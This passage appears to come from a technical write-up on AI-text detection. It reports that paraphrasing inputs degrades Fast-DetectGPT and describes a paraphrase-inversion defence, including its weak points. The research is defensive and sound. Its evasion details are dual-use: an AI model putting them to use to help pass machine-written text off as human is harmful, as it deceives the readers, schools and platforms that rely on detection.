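*Modeling the Attack* recommends testing PIFE against attackers who deliberately keep the differences in v small. A good paraphrase may already keep them small, even if the attacker doesn't intend it to.

### Paraphrasing a document before scoring it

An attacker can choose a document's wording but can't control how a paraphraser will reword it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* tested whether a detector of AI-written text could exploit this. The experiment used 100 human documents, 100 AI documents, and paraphrased versions of the AI documents as attacks. It generated five paraphrases of each document and scored them instead of the original. The table shows the results for Fast-DetectGPT, which gives higher scores to text that seems more like AI writing.

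| | Document itself | Its paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, AI text | 4.56 | −0.50 |
| Average score, human text | −0.24 | −1.68 |
| AUROC, unaltered AI text | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| AUROC, paraphrased AI text | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The gap between the average scores of human and AI texts shrank from 4.80 to 1.18. The AUROC of a simpler detector based on average log probability also fell, from 0.86 to 0.63. The idea of rewriting the text first came from the finding that DIPPER makes text look more like AI writing, but here rewriting lowered both average scores, and the AI texts' average fell much further.

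The exact figures are uncertain because the sample had 200 source documents. The sample also seems to have been easy, since Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on the larger set of unaltered texts was at most 0.83 with GPT-family scoring models. Still, the drop is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

A topic classifier loses little accuracy when a paraphraser rewrites its input, because a report of a football match is still a sports story after it is reworded. Rewriting does more harm when the task is to tell whether a person or a machine wrote the text, since that depends mostly on the wording the paraphraser replaces. It would also harm a detector of adversarial text that looks for odd words or a paraphraser's habits. Wang and colleagues' combined defence avoids this problem by giving the detector the text as received and rewriting only the classifier's input.

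### Rewriting back towards the original

One kind of rewriting, undoing a paraphrase, does help to detect AI text. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024) trained the language model Mistral-7B to recover the original text from a paraphrase. Their system first decides whether a text is a paraphrase. If so, it generates 100 guesses at the original, picks the one whose style is furthest from the paraphrase, and passes that to an ordinary AI-text detector.

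Rivera Soto and colleagues tested whether rewriting the input first helps detection on Reddit comments, scientific abstracts and film reviews. Each test set had 500 human texts, 500 paraphrases of human texts and 500 paraphrases of AI texts, and the detector had to classify the human texts and their paraphrases as human. With rewriting, the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT rose from 0.66 to 0.84 on Reddit, from 0.83 to 0.91 on the abstracts and from 0.74 to 0.89 on the reviews. They report an average gain of 22% over seven detectors, which is a relative increase; the absolute increase in AUROC was about 0.12.

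This is consistent with the experiment with plain paraphrases, because an ordinary paraphraser moves human and AI texts towards its own style, while the inversion model is meant to move each text back towards its author's. Prompting language models to do the same didn't work. When Rivera Soto and colleagues asked them to undo their own paraphrases, even the best of 100 attempts shared few word sequences with the original.

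The system's weak point is deciding which texts to invert. One version counts how many edits the inversion model makes, on the assumption that it changes untouched human writing less. This method scored an F1 of 79 on Reddit and on the reviews, but 52 on the abstracts, where using it lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.78. Two thirds of the test texts were paraphrases, so if F1 refers to finding paraphrases, labeling every text a paraphrase would have scored 80. A separately trained classifier scored 94 on Reddit, but only 67 and 72 on the other two sets.

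DIPPER generated the paraphrases of the abstracts and reviews with its reordering setting at zero, so the inversion model mostly learned to restore changed wording in those texts. Its ability to put rearranged sentences back in order remains largely untested.
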